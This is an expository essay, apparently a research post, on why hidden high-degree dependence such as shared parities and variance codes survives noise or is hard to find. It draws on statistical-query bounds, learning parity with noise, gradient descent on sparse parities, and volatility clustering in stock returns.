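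A function that copies a single bit is more stable than any vote. In *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz asked which function is the most stable when no single bit matters much. The *influence* of a bit is the probability that flipping it alone changes the output. They proved that if a function is balanced between +1 and −1 and all its influences are small, its stability can exceed (2/π) arcsin ρ only by a margin that shrinks to zero as the influences do. This limit is the stability of a majority vote, written another way. According to *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012), any low-influence function that nearly reaches the limit is close to a weighted majority.

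A similar result holds for information. In 2013, Kumar and Courtade conjectured that no one-bit summary of a random string retains more information about a noisy copy than one of the string's own bits. Several groups proved this in September 2026, including Vu and Tran (2026) in *Dictators are most informative* and Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026) in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*. At ε = 0.01, a single bit retains 0.92 bits of information, a parity of two retains 0.86 and a parity of a hundred retains 0.013. For summaries of eight or more bits, however, Mahdavifar and Beirami showed that some nonlinear summaries built from error-correcting codes retain more than the same number of original bits.

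These theorems assume that the bits were independent and fair before the noise arrived. The variables in a variance code are not independent, because they share a spread. The theorems therefore don't show that linear methods are sufficient in general, even though such methods easily detect both single bits and majority votes.

### The argument from physics

These facts suggest a general argument against high-degree codes in nature:

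1. Information that reaches a distant place has passed through many noisy steps.
2. Only functions that are stable under noise survive those steps.
3. Functions of high degree are unstable.
4. Information at a distance is therefore of low degree.

In *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, Wentworth offered a reward for a mathematical description of insensitive functions and argued that natural abstractions have to be insensitive because different agents never have exactly the same data. If 10% of the bits in a long string are missing, an observer can still guess the majority correctly about nine times in ten, but a single missing bit is enough to hide the parity.

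Almost all functions are closer to parity than to majority in this respect, as the random function in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* illustrates. If 50 of its million input bits are unknown, 2⁵⁰ inputs remain possible, and the output for each was set by a coin toss. The share of +1s among these outputs typically differs from one half by only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The information that the known bits give about the output is proportional to the square of that difference, so almost none is left, and each further unknown bit halves the remaining information.

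Bit flips do similar damage. A random function is certain to keep its value only if no bit flips. Otherwise its output is a fresh coin toss, so its average stability for n bits is (1−ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that each bit flips. For a million bits, this is only 0.37 even if ε is one in a million.

A property of a whole system can be fragile. In bond percolation, each link of a grid is open or closed at random. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) gives whether an open path crosses the grid as an example of a natural function in physics that is extremely sensitive to noise.

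### What happens over many steps

The Telephone Theorem supports the idea that distance is a severe filter, but it doesn't favour low degree. Suppose two successive messages, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁, contain the same information about a source. Someone who reads either one then assigns the same probabilities to the possible states of the source. Those probabilities are a function of Mₙ and also a function of Mₙ₊₁:

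fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

This is the conserved quantity in the theorem, and the proof does not restrict its degree. For example, if the coins in a row turn over only in even numbers, the parity of the number of heads is conserved. Ruling this out requires the extra assumption that noise can flip single coins.

If each bit flips independently with probability ε at every step, a product of k bits has a correlation of (1−2ε)ᵏᵗ with its initial value after t steps. The correlation falls to 37% after about 1/(2εk) steps, a time inversely proportional to the product's degree, k. At ε = 0.01, that is 50 steps for a single bit, 25 for a product of two and half a step for a product of a hundred.

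Low degree alone isn't enough for survival, though. After 100 steps a single bit has a correlation of only 0.13 with its original value, and the majority of a random string does even worse, at 0.08. Redundancy protects a message. If 101 bits all start with the same value, a majority vote after 100 steps is right 91% of the time. With 1,001 bits it is wrong only about once in 100,000. A parity, however, becomes more fragile as bits are added to it.

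Information can also make copies of itself as it spreads. Suppose each holder of a bit passes noisy copies to b others, who do the same. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, cite the exact condition under which the latest generation still reveals something about the original bit, however many generations have passed:

b(1−2ε)² > 1

With two copies per holder, information survives if ε is below 14.6%. In a similar example from Wentworth, someone cuts two new pieces to match a piece of string, throws the original away, and repeats this with each new piece. Every cut adds an error, but the average length in later generations never differs from the original by more than the typical error of one cut. The averages of successive generations become almost equal, which is enough for the Telephone Theorem even though no single step transmits the length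 exactly. A linear method can also find this average.

### Systems that repair errors

Information lasts longer still if the network corrects errors before they accumulate. Makur and colleagues had shown that in suitable random networks, where each node takes the majority of three or more noisy inputs, the starting bit survives to any depth if the noise is below a threshold. With three inputs, the threshold is a flip probability of one in six. The layers need to grow only logarithmically with depth, whereas the layers of a tree without error correction must grow exponentially.

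Magnets do something similar. In the Ising model, each spin on a grid has lower energy when it points the same way as its neighbours, so a stray reversed spin tends to turn back. Hong, Guo and Lucas (2024), in *Quantum memory at nonzero temperature in a thermodynamically trivial system*, note that a cold two-dimensional Ising magnet keeps the sign of its magnetization for a time that grows exponentially with its size. Hard disks rely on the same kind of stability. *Operator Quantum Error Correcting Subsystems for Self-Correcting Quantum Memories* explains that a one-dimensional chain doesn't repair itself. A reversed stretch of the chain adds the same energy whatever its length, so it can grow without any extra energy.

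Repair can also protect high-degree dependence in systems with suitable interactions. Hong and colleagues studied low-density parity-check codes, systems whose energy depends on the products of small groups of spins. Below a critical temperature, these systems store a number of bits proportional to their size for exponentially long times. In a typical code with a random stored message, any two spins are uncorrelated, yet the two halves of the system share a great deal of information. However, the groups have to connect spins at arbitrary distances, and a typical code can't be laid out in three-dimensional space with only short-range links.

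Castelnovo and Chamon, in *Topological order and topological entropy in classical systems*, describe a model in which local rules produce a long parity code. Spins sit on the links of a square grid that wraps around into a torus, and the product of the four spins around each square must be +1. If we multiply together the products for all the squares between two parallel loops that run all the way around the torus, every spin between the loops appears twice and cancels. The product of the spins on one loop must therefore equal the product on the other. If this shared product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, two loops of 100 spins are exactly equivalent to the two rooms with 100 coins each.

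This code depends on the rule having no exceptions. If squares break the rule independently with probability q, the correlation between the loops is (1 − 2q)ⁿ, where n is the number of squares between them. For loops of 100 spins that are ten rows apart, the correlation is 0.82 when one square in 10,000 breaks the rule, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when one in 100 does. Castelnovo and Chamon measure this hidden order with an entropy that drops to zero in the limit of a large system if any exceptions are possible.

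Parity can last in a real material if single flips are rare. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and adding or removing a pair doesn't change whether their number is even or odd. In *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, Microsoft Quantum (2026) found that the electron parity of a tiny wire coupled to a superconductor typically lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds in the company's earlier devices, which used aluminium instead of lead. The wire resembles the row of coins that turn over only in even numbers, except that stray unpaired electrons eventually change its parity. Even this stability required a purpose-built device at very low temperature.

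Machines also preserve parities by protecting each bit separately. If a machine stores every bit three times and takes the majority, the error rate per bit falls from 1% to 0.03%, and a 100-bit parity keeps a correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.13. Digital circuits further protect each bit by restoring its voltage to the full level before small errors build up.

Long parities can therefore survive in files for decades, but they usually come with ordinary correlations, because two copies of a file match bit by bit. Sharing a parity without any correlation requires a process that computes the product and stores only the result elsewhere. Checksums and the spare disk in some storage arrays work this way. The argument from physics doesn't apply to these or other systems that copy data and correct errors.

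### Chaos raises the degree first

Chaos in a deterministic system changes the form of information without destroying it. In the billiard-ball gas of *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, an observer starts out knowing the leading digits of each position well and the later digits not at all. The motion mixes the two, so the observer ends up knowing a lot about how the digits are related but almost nothing about any single digit, like someone who knows that two coins match but not whether they show heads or tails.

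The degree can rise quickly in a long row of coins. Suppose that at each step every coin becomes the product of itself and its right-hand neighbour. Each coin is then the product of two original coins after one step, four after three steps, and 64 after 63 steps. (The number falls at some steps in between, because coins that appear twice cancel.) A coin at step 63 still shares a full bit with the original row, but someone who is missing one of its 64 original coins can't predict it at all.

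Now let each coin flip with a probability of 1% after every step. Over 63 steps, 665 possible flips could each reverse the late coin, so its correlation with the product of the 64 original coins is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Without mixing, a coin that stays in place for 63 steps under the same noise keeps a correlation of 0.28 with its original value. Makur and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a grid that starts from a single bit, in which each interior node multiplies two noisy inputs. As the depth grows, even an observer who sees a whole layer can do no better than guess the starting bit, however low the noise.

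High-degree dependence is therefore most likely at intermediate distances, where mixing has begun but noise hasn't yet erased the result. Nearby variables can still have ordinary correlations, and over long distances only conserved or repaired quantities remain. Hidden dependence could still exist between two neighbouring image patches or two nearby moments, since the long-distance argument doesn't rule it out, but finding out whether natural data contain it requires measurement.

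### Low degree is not degree one

Noise weakens a product more when it contains more distinct variables, and a square contains only one. In Mossel and colleagues' definition of noise, which works for variables of any type, each variable keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a fresh random value. For fair bits, this is the same as flipping each bit with probability ε, because a fresh bit differs from the original half the time.

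In the two-spread example, where the variance is 1 or 4 and each block has 100 variables, this noise at ρ = 0.98 replaces about two variables per block with fresh draws from the overall distribution. The correlation between the two blocks' average squares falls from 0.930 to 0.927. For 100-bit blocks that share a parity, the same noise reduces the correlation between their parities from 1 to 0.018.

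Measurement error doesn't do much harm to the variance code either. Independent noise with a variance of 1 raises the two variances from 1 and 4 to 2 and 5, which makes them harder to tell apart. With 50 variables, the chance of misreading the latent rises from 0.03% to about 1%, but doubling the number of variables brings it below 0.1%.

Sign-symmetric codes can be just as robust. Suppose a block of 100 bits follows one of two patterns that agree in exactly half their positions, and a coin toss decides whether to flip every bit in the block. Two such blocks with independent coin tosses have no covariance. If noise then flips 30% of the bits, the block still matches its own pattern or that pattern's inverse in about 70 places, and matches the other pattern in about 50. An observer who knows the patterns can pick the right one more than 99% of the time. The dependence has degree two, and the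 information is spread over so many pairs of bits that losing some of them has little effect.

The argument from physics is therefore good evidence that distant parts of a gas or a rock don't share long parities, since nothing there corrects errors in individual variables. It doesn't justify relying on covariance, which misses even the temperature of a gas if the variables are velocities.

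## The computational cost of finding an unknown parity

Computing the parity of five coins, each coded as +1 or −1, takes only four multiplications, but we must first know which coins to multiply. If there are 100 coins, there are about 75 million possible sets of five. A parity can therefore be impractical to find even when it survives noise.

In the earlier example, two blocks of 100 bits share one parity, which involves three bits from each block. If it involves five bits from each block instead, there are 5.7 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair a set of five from A with a set of five from B. Checking one pair is easy because its two products agree in every observation if the pair is right and in about half if it is wrong. After 70 observations, the chance that any wrong pair has agreed every time is about one in 200,000, so 70 observations contain enough information to identify the parity. But checking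 every pair would take more than two months at a billion pairs per second. With ten bits hidden in each block of 1,000, there are 7 × 10⁴⁶ pairs, too many for any computer to check.

### What averages can reveal

Most statistical methods use data only through averages, such as means, covariances and frequencies. Kearns (1998) formalized this approach in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. A *statistical query (SQ) algorithm* submits a tolerance τ and a function of one observation, and receives the function's true average to within τ. It has no access to individual observations. Averaging over about 1/τ² observations gives this accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 observations.

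Kearns wanted a general way to design learning algorithms that tolerate noise. He proved that if a statistical query (SQ) algorithm can learn a class of rules efficiently, the class stays efficiently learnable when the labels are wrong at any rate below one half. SQ algorithms could learn nearly every class that researchers knew how to learn. The notable exception was parity, which Kearns proved no efficient SQ algorithm can learn.

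The proof is easiest to follow with one block x and a lamp y that shows the parity of an unknown set S, so that y = χ_S(x). Any query g(x,y) with values ±1 splits into a part that ignores the lamp and a part that the lamp multiplies:

g(x,y) = g₀(x) + y g₁(x)

Its average is E[g₀] + E[g₁χ_S]. Since E[g₀] is the same for every S, the answer depends on S only through E[g₁χ_S], the correlation between g₁ and the parity. Distinct parities are uncorrelated, and the squares of their correlations with g₁ add up to E[g₁²], which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with g₁. For all the others, E[g₀] is an acceptable answer, and it rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

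To find one parity among M candidates, an SQ algorithm therefore needs about Mτ² queries. Equivalently, the number of queries times the number of observations behind each must be at least about M. In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) generalised the argument from parities to any class that contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. Their bound doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about what computers can do.

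For parities of exactly k of n bits, M grows as nᵏ. If the parity can involve any number of bits, M is 2ⁿ, so either the number of queries or the number of observations must be at least about 2^(n/2). Jackson (2000), in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, proved a lower bound of this order on the running time.

Two blocks of bits have no label to predict, but *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* extends the statistical query (SQ) approach beyond labelled data, so the same proof applies to pairs of sets, one from each block. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so an SQ algorithm needs at least 570 billion queries. The paper also argues that almost all algorithms in practical use have a version that relies only on averages.

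### Solving for the parity

Without noise, schoolbook algebra finds the parity almost at once. Write the bits as 0 and 1 instead of ±1, and add them by the rule 1 + 1 = 0, which is the arithmetic of the two-element field. A product of signs then becomes a sum, and the shared parity becomes a linear equation:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₀z₂₀₀ = 0

The z's are the 200 bits of both blocks, and each unknown w is 1 if its bit is in the parity and 0 if it isn't. Each observation provides values for the z's, which gives one equation for the w's. Once 199 of these equations are independent, the only solutions are the correct w's and all zeros. A sample of 210 observations contains that many independent equations more than 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination solves them in about eight million operations on single bits.

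Gaussian elimination doesn't depend on how many bits are in the parity, so it works just as well if the parity includes all 100 bits in each block. The statistical query (SQ) bound doesn't apply to it because it uses individual observations exactly, which no set of approximate averages can replace. For the same reason, a single wrong equation can make the result wrong.

### Learning parity with noise

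If each bit flips 1% of the time, the ten-bit rule fails in 9% of observations. About 150 observations still contain enough information to identify the right pair of sets almost every time. But a sample of 200 observations is free of errors only about once in 200 million attempts, and each attempt requires a full elimination.

| | 5 bits in each block of 100 | 10 bits in each block of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
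| Sets in one block | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Pairs of sets | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Observations for elimination without noise | about 210 | about 2,010 |
| Observations that break the rule if 1% of bits flip | 9% | 17% |
| Eliminations needed with that noise | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁵⁸ |

Computer scientists call this problem *learning parity with noise* (LPN). They know no efficient algorithm for it, and several cryptographic schemes are secure only if none exists. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), most researchers believe that finding a parity of k bits out of n takes a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, even when the noise rate is very low.

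*Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives the best-known improvement on brute force. Its algorithm works because adding two observations bit by bit produces another valid observation, with zeros wherever the two agree. Suppose a lamp shows the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits and is wrong 10% of the time. The algorithm divides the bits into five groups of 20 and sorts five million observations by their first group, which has about a million possible values. Among observations with the same value, it picks one and adds it to each of the others, so that their first group becomes all zeros.

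Four such rounds clear 80 of the bits and leave about 800,000 sums, each built from 16 original observations. The errors in those observations accumulate, so the lamp's correlation with the parity falls from 0.8 to 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03. That is still easy to detect with so many sums, and only 20 bits are left to search, so there are about a million subsets to check instead of 10³⁰.

Larger problems require either bigger groups, which need more observations, or more rounds, each of which squares the remaining correlation. The running time is therefore only slightly better than exponential in n. The algorithm was still the first efficient noise-tolerant one for a class that no SQ algorithm can learn efficiently, namely parities confined to slightly more than log n known bits.

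When the parity is short, having two blocks allows a faster search. For each set of five bits in A, the search records the product of those bits in each of 27 observations, giving a string of 27 signs. It does the same for B. With 1% noise, the right pair gives identical strings 7.5% of the time, and about 42 million wrong pairs do so by chance. Sorting the 150 million strings groups identical ones, and further observations quickly rule out the wrong pairs. This takes 13 attempts on average, so an ordinary computer can find the five-bit parity despite the noise. At low noise, the amount of computation grows roughly with the number of sets in one block instead of the number of pairs. For ten bits out of 1,000, one block still produces 2.6 × 10²³ strings.

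The search becomes much easier if the investigator can choose the bits. Someone with a lamp that shows the parity can turn over one coin at a time and see whether the lamp changes, which identifies the set in 100 trials. If the errors in the lamp's readings are independent, repeating the trials averages them out. Blum and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that extends this to any function of n bits. It finds every product whose correlation with the output exceeds a threshold θ, in time polynomial in n and 1/θ.

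Peng (2026), in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*, proved that letting an observer choose which strings to ask about can make an infeasible learning task feasible. In the simplest case, the hidden structure is the set of all strings that satisfy certain linear equations, and the observer draws from a version of that set with some strings added and others removed. If these changes amount to less than a third of the original set, only one hidden set fits. A polynomial number of draws then contains enough information to describe the hidden set approximately, but no efficient algorithm can extract the description if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The task becomes feasible when the observer can also ask whether chosen strings belong to the altered set.

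### Gradient descent on sparse parities

People who look for unknown nonlinear relations in data usually train a neural network. Training by gradient descent repeatedly computes the *gradient*, which shows how the average error would respond to a small change in each weight. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the SQ bound applies to training on a full data set because the gradient is an average. The paper also cites an extension to training in small batches, which holds under limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients.

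Neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 types of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of settings they tried, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in a fifth or more of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, though the scaling got worse on larger problems. Most networks stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved suddenly.

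This looks like random search, but random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. Barak and colleagues traced the success to a small, steady signal in the gradient. For a neuron that responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient for the weight on bit i is proportional to the average of

y xᵢ σ′(w·x)

where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response. Multiplying the parity y by xᵢ removes bit i if the parity contains it and adds bit i if it doesn't. The gradient for a relevant bit therefore depends on how strongly σ′ correlates with a product of k−1 bits, and for an irrelevant bit with a product of k+1 bits. If the neuron weights all its inputs equally, the correlation is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit and about n times smaller for an irrelevant one. The relevant weights thus grow slightly faster, long before accuracy improves.

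The size of this signal also determines how much data is needed. For five bits out of 100, the signal is about one ten-thousandth, ignoring constant factors. An average over N observations has an error of about 1/√N, so detecting the signal takes about 10⁸ observations. In general, the number is of order nᵏ⁻¹. Kou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient succeeds with about this many observations, matching the SQ lower bound.

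A larger network can learn a parity from fewer observations. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough to compute their parity, whatever the size of the block. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) showed in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that finding the bits takes more. In their model of training, the number of distinct first-layer features times the number of observations must reach about nᵏ⁻¹, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the 100-bit example, a network with a thousand features would need about 100,000 observations. After training, the network no longer needs most of those features.

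Furman and colleagues studied where training gets stuck in tree tensor networks, simplified networks that combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. They proved that for any target such a network can represent, including a parity, every local minimum is a global one, provided that the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. The obstacle is a plateau around a half-learned parity of n bits, rather than a bad local minimum. On the plateau, the error falls only with the (n/2)th power of the distance moved, or a higher power. For 100 bits, a step of length 0.1 would lower the error by about 10⁻⁵⁰.

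Better training methods can shorten a plateau. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) rescales the gradient so that training advances equally fast in all of the gradient's principal directions. On sparse parities, networks trained this way reached high accuracy on new data much sooner than networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. The method still uses the data only through gradients, so the SQ bound limits it too.

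### Easier signals along the way

All these costs assume that no smaller group of bits gives anything away. Suppose instead that the brightness of the lamp depends on

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅

Now x₁ is the only one of the 100 bits that correlates with the brightness. Once we know x₁, we can multiply it by each of the other 99 bits and see which product correlates. Three more rounds find the remaining bits, for a total of 490 tests instead of 75 million. Researchers call this structure a *staircase*, and gradient descent can also learn it.

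In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 16 bits and required it to write 16 pairs of bits. The model can choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must be the parity of that choice, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely correct. They first trained the model on 1,024 worked examples and then rewarded it for correct answers, but it never received more than the small reward for using the right format. When they instead revealed most of each solution and hid more of it as the model improved, the model learned the task in under 700 rounds of training.

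Redundancy within a block can also reveal the steps. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) studied a model in which a few hidden bits each have many noisy copies among the observed variables. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity. They proved that if the copies are informative enough, a simplified form of gradient descent needs a number of observations that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of variables. The size of their network still grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits, so the result applies only when there are few of them.

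For example, suppose the five relevant bits in each block are hidden, and the block's 100 observed variables are 20 noisy copies of each bit, with a 10% chance of error per copy. Copies of the same bit correlate strongly, so covariance within a block sorts the variables into five groups. A majority vote in each group recovers its hidden bit with an error rate below 0.01%. Each block then has only 31 possible products, which leaves 961 pairs to check. The covariance between the blocks is still zero.

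### One hidden direction in continuous data

The continuous version of a hidden set of bits is a hidden direction. In the *spiked cumulant model*, half of the observations are lists of d independent standard Gaussian values. The others are the same except along one unknown direction u, where each value is a ±1 coin toss plus Gaussian noise, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The label tells us which group an observation belongs to. All means and covariances are the same in both groups, and symmetry makes the third moments the same too, so the label first becomes visible at degree four. (Cumulants are combinations of moments that vanish above degree two for Gaussian data.)

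Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, worked out how much data it takes to tell the two groups apart. In their main experiment, the average fourth power along u is 1.35, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Someone who knows u can therefore detect the difference with a few dozen observations. They proved that if u is unknown, reliable detection requires a number of observations that grows at least in proportion to d. An exhaustive search over possible directions succeeded with about that many observations, but its running time grows exponentially with d.

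Efficient methods appear to need about d² observations for d variables, which is about a million rather than thousands when d is 1,000. Székely and colleagues proved that polynomials of low degree (slightly above the logarithm of the number of observations) can't separate the groups with fewer observations. The claim that no other efficient algorithm can do so depends on the *low-degree conjecture* that such polynomials do as well as any efficient algorithm on sufficiently symmetric problems that tolerate a little noise.

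The noise condition is needed because algorithms like elimination can succeed without noise. Ilias Zadik and colleagues showed in 2022 that lattice reduction, a method from number theory, recovers u from only d + 1 observations when the values along u are exactly ±1, with no noise.

Two-layer neural networks learned to distinguish the groups with about d² observations, which matches the best efficient methods. Random features, a method that fixes its nonlinear features in advance, did no better than guessing with the same amount of data.

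Knowing that few variables matter also makes it easier to find a direction. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) covers a related problem in which a label depends on one direction in Gaussian data. If that direction involves only k of the d variables, with k well below √d, a gradient-based method needs about kˢ observations, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the SQ lower bound. Here s is the lowest degree at which the direction correlates with some function of the label.

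Simple training needs more than d² observations when it has no other information about the direction. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, analysed a single neuron trained on each observation once. It needs about d³ observations to find a direction that differs only in its fourth and higher moments, but only about d(log d)² to find one with an unusual variance.

If the data contain one direction of each kind and the latents behind them are independent, finding the higher-moment direction is just as slow. But if the latents are positively correlated, even weakly, the neuron finds both directions with about d(log d)² observations. For 1,000 variables, that is about 50,000 observations instead of about a billion, ignoring constants. The neuron first turns towards the direction with unusual variance, and the correlation then creates a slope in the error that leads it to the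 other direction. Placing the two directions closer together does not have this effect.

In a simulation with 128 variables, a two-layer network began to learn the higher-moment direction after about 10,000 steps when the latents were correlated and after about a million when they were independent. High-degree dependence is therefore hardest to find when it is isolated from simpler signals. Whether natural data contain such isolated dependence is an empirical question.

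### Information that nobody can extract

Mutual information does not depend on how much computation is needed to extract it. With 1% noise, the two blocks of 100 bits share 0.56 bits per observation, whether or not anyone knows which bits to multiply.

In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the observer, called *V-information*. It starts from a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use:

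I_V(A→Λ) = H_V(Λ) − H_V(Λ|A)

Each rule assigns probabilities to the values of Λ, and its score is the average −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Λ|A) is the lowest score any rule in V achieves when it can use A, and H_V(Λ) is the lowest without A. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

If V contains the rules of logistic regression, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, then the first pair of coins in the four-coin example has zero V-information about Λ. Adding the product of the two coins as a third input raises the V-information to one bit, its maximum. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information, which fits the everyday sense in which a decrypted message is more informative than an encrypted one.

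V-information accounts for the difficulty of using a rule but not of finding it. If V includes a rule for every product of five bits out of 100, one of those rules predicts a noise-free parity perfectly, so the V-information is one bit. But an observer who hasn't yet searched the 75 million candidates can't predict the parity at all.

*Computational entropy*, a concept from cryptography, does account for the search. A variable has computational entropy of at least h bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some variable with h bits of ordinary entropy. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby used this definition to build pseudorandom generators. Suppose someone secretly picks a random long parity across two large blocks, and the rule fails in 10% of observations. If LPN is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting data from independent coin tosses.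 The data then have the computational entropy of two unrelated blocks, so by this measure the blocks share no information. But someone who knows the parity can detect the relationship from only a few dozen observations.

Whether information counts as shared depends on what an observer knows and how much they can compute. The definition of a natural latent ignores both and requires only that functions from each block to Λ exist. For a parity, exact redundancy means that the linear equation never fails, so Gaussian elimination can find it. The hard cases are parities that are only approximately redundant and functions more complicated than parity. For instance, a good cipher can hide an exactly shared bit from every known efficient method.

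Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't address the cost of finding the parity, because it assumes that two agents already make the same predictions about the blocks. If those predictions are accurate, both agents must already have found the parity. Two agents who have not found it will treat the blocks as independent, so their predictions also match, and the natural latent under their shared model is a constant.

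## Variance and texture dependence in markets, images and sound

Unlike a long parity, which can be impractical to find, some hidden dependence in natural data is easy to detect. In stock prices, photographs and sound recordings, distant blocks often share a latent variable that barely affects ordinary correlations, but squaring the data makes it obvious. Specialists have known this for decades, and much of their routine preprocessing converts the dependence into a form that linear methods can use.

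### Calm and turbulent markets

A *return* is the change in the logarithm of a price, which for small moves is close to the percentage change. *The Bounce Has No Direction* (Portnaya, 2026) analysed 8,403 daily returns from 1993 to 2026 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The correlation between returns was −0.081 one day apart, −0.016 two days apart and 0.001 ten days apart. A linear forecast from the previous day's return would therefore remove only about 0.65% of the variance.

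Even this small correlation of −0.081 is less certain than it looks. It is 7.4 standard errors from zero if the spread of returns is assumed constant, but only 3.5 with a formula that allows the spread to change. The direction of one day's move also did not predict the next day's direction to a statistically significant degree. Correlation gives large moves more weight, so the reversals were probably concentrated on days with large moves. The Madrid stock index is a more extreme case. For its daily returns from 2019 to 2025, *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) reports that the usual test found significant linear correlation and a robust version found none.

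A correlation between signed returns can't establish Portnaya's conclusion that large moves tend to be followed by smaller ones, and direct measurements of size suggest the opposite. *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) quotes Benoît Mandelbrot's observation that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign". This pattern is called *volatility clustering*, where *volatility* means the spread of returns. Cont reports that absolute returns stay positively correlated for several weeks, across many kinds of assets and periods. *A Long Memory Property of Stock Market Returns and a New Model* (2010), a reprint of a 1993 paper, also found much more correlation between absolute returns than between the returns themselves.

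Cont's (2001) review, *Empirical properties of asset returns*, listed statistical properties that many markets share. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, checked the list against every reported trade in 30 large US stocks over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019. Linear correlation in one-minute returns was hard to distinguish from noise after about eight minutes, but absolute returns stayed correlated for more than 100 minutes for most of the stocks.

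According to Cont's list, the correlation of absolute returns falls roughly as a power of the time between them, with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.4. At an exponent of 0.3, the correlation is 41% of its one-day value after 20 days and 25% after 100 days.

Cont attributes the lack of linear correlation in price changes to traders who profit from any that appears and so remove it. If a rise today made a rise tomorrow likely, they would buy today, and their buying would push the price up at once. Traders can't tell whether to buy or sell from a forecast that tomorrow's move will be large, so their trading leaves volatility clustering in place.

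### What a linear method loses in a market

The standard model of volatility clustering is *GARCH*, which extends Engle's ARCH model by carrying over part of the previous day's variance:

σₜ² = α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁²

Here yₜ is the return on day t and σₜ² is its variance given the past. Cont notes that α₁ + β is usually very close to 1 for stocks, which makes volatility change slowly. Portnaya's simulations use α₁ = 0.09 and β = 0.90. With these values, squared returns have a correlation of 0.35 from one day to the next and 0.13 after 100 days.

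In the same model, the average squared return over 20 trading days, about a month, has a correlation of 0.80 with that of the next month and 0.65 with that of the month after. CCA on the daily returns of any two of these months would give correlations of zero.

How long volatility persists is harder to establish. *Occasional structural breaks and long memory* shows that correlations in volatility also decay slowly if volatility occasionally jumps to a new level and stays there. For absolute S&P 500 returns, a model with such jumps fitted marginally better than one with a gradually fading memory. If the jumps are real, distant months share a volatility level when no jump separates them, but the level may differ greatly before and after a jump. Under either model, covariance between returns misses the dependence in volatility.

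In some series, the latent variable shifts the mean as well as the variance. Engle first applied ARCH to UK inflation and found that its variance rose substantially in the 1970s. Average inflation was also high in that decade, so the level of the series carried part of the information about the latent variable.

Stock returns have little trend compared with their daily noise. Suppose the market is equally likely to be calm or turbulent, with daily standard deviations of 0.8% and 2% respectively and average daily returns that differ by 0.1 percentage points. The average returns of two 20-day blocks in the same state then have a correlation of only 0.02. But the sizes of the 20 returns in a block identify its state with an error rate of at most about 1.2%.

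A latent can also connect the mean of one block to the spread of another. Cont's list includes the *leverage effect*, in which volatility tends to rise after losses. This dependence is linear in the earlier block and quadratic in the later one, so correlations between returns miss it too. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found no consistent leverage effect in their 30 stocks.

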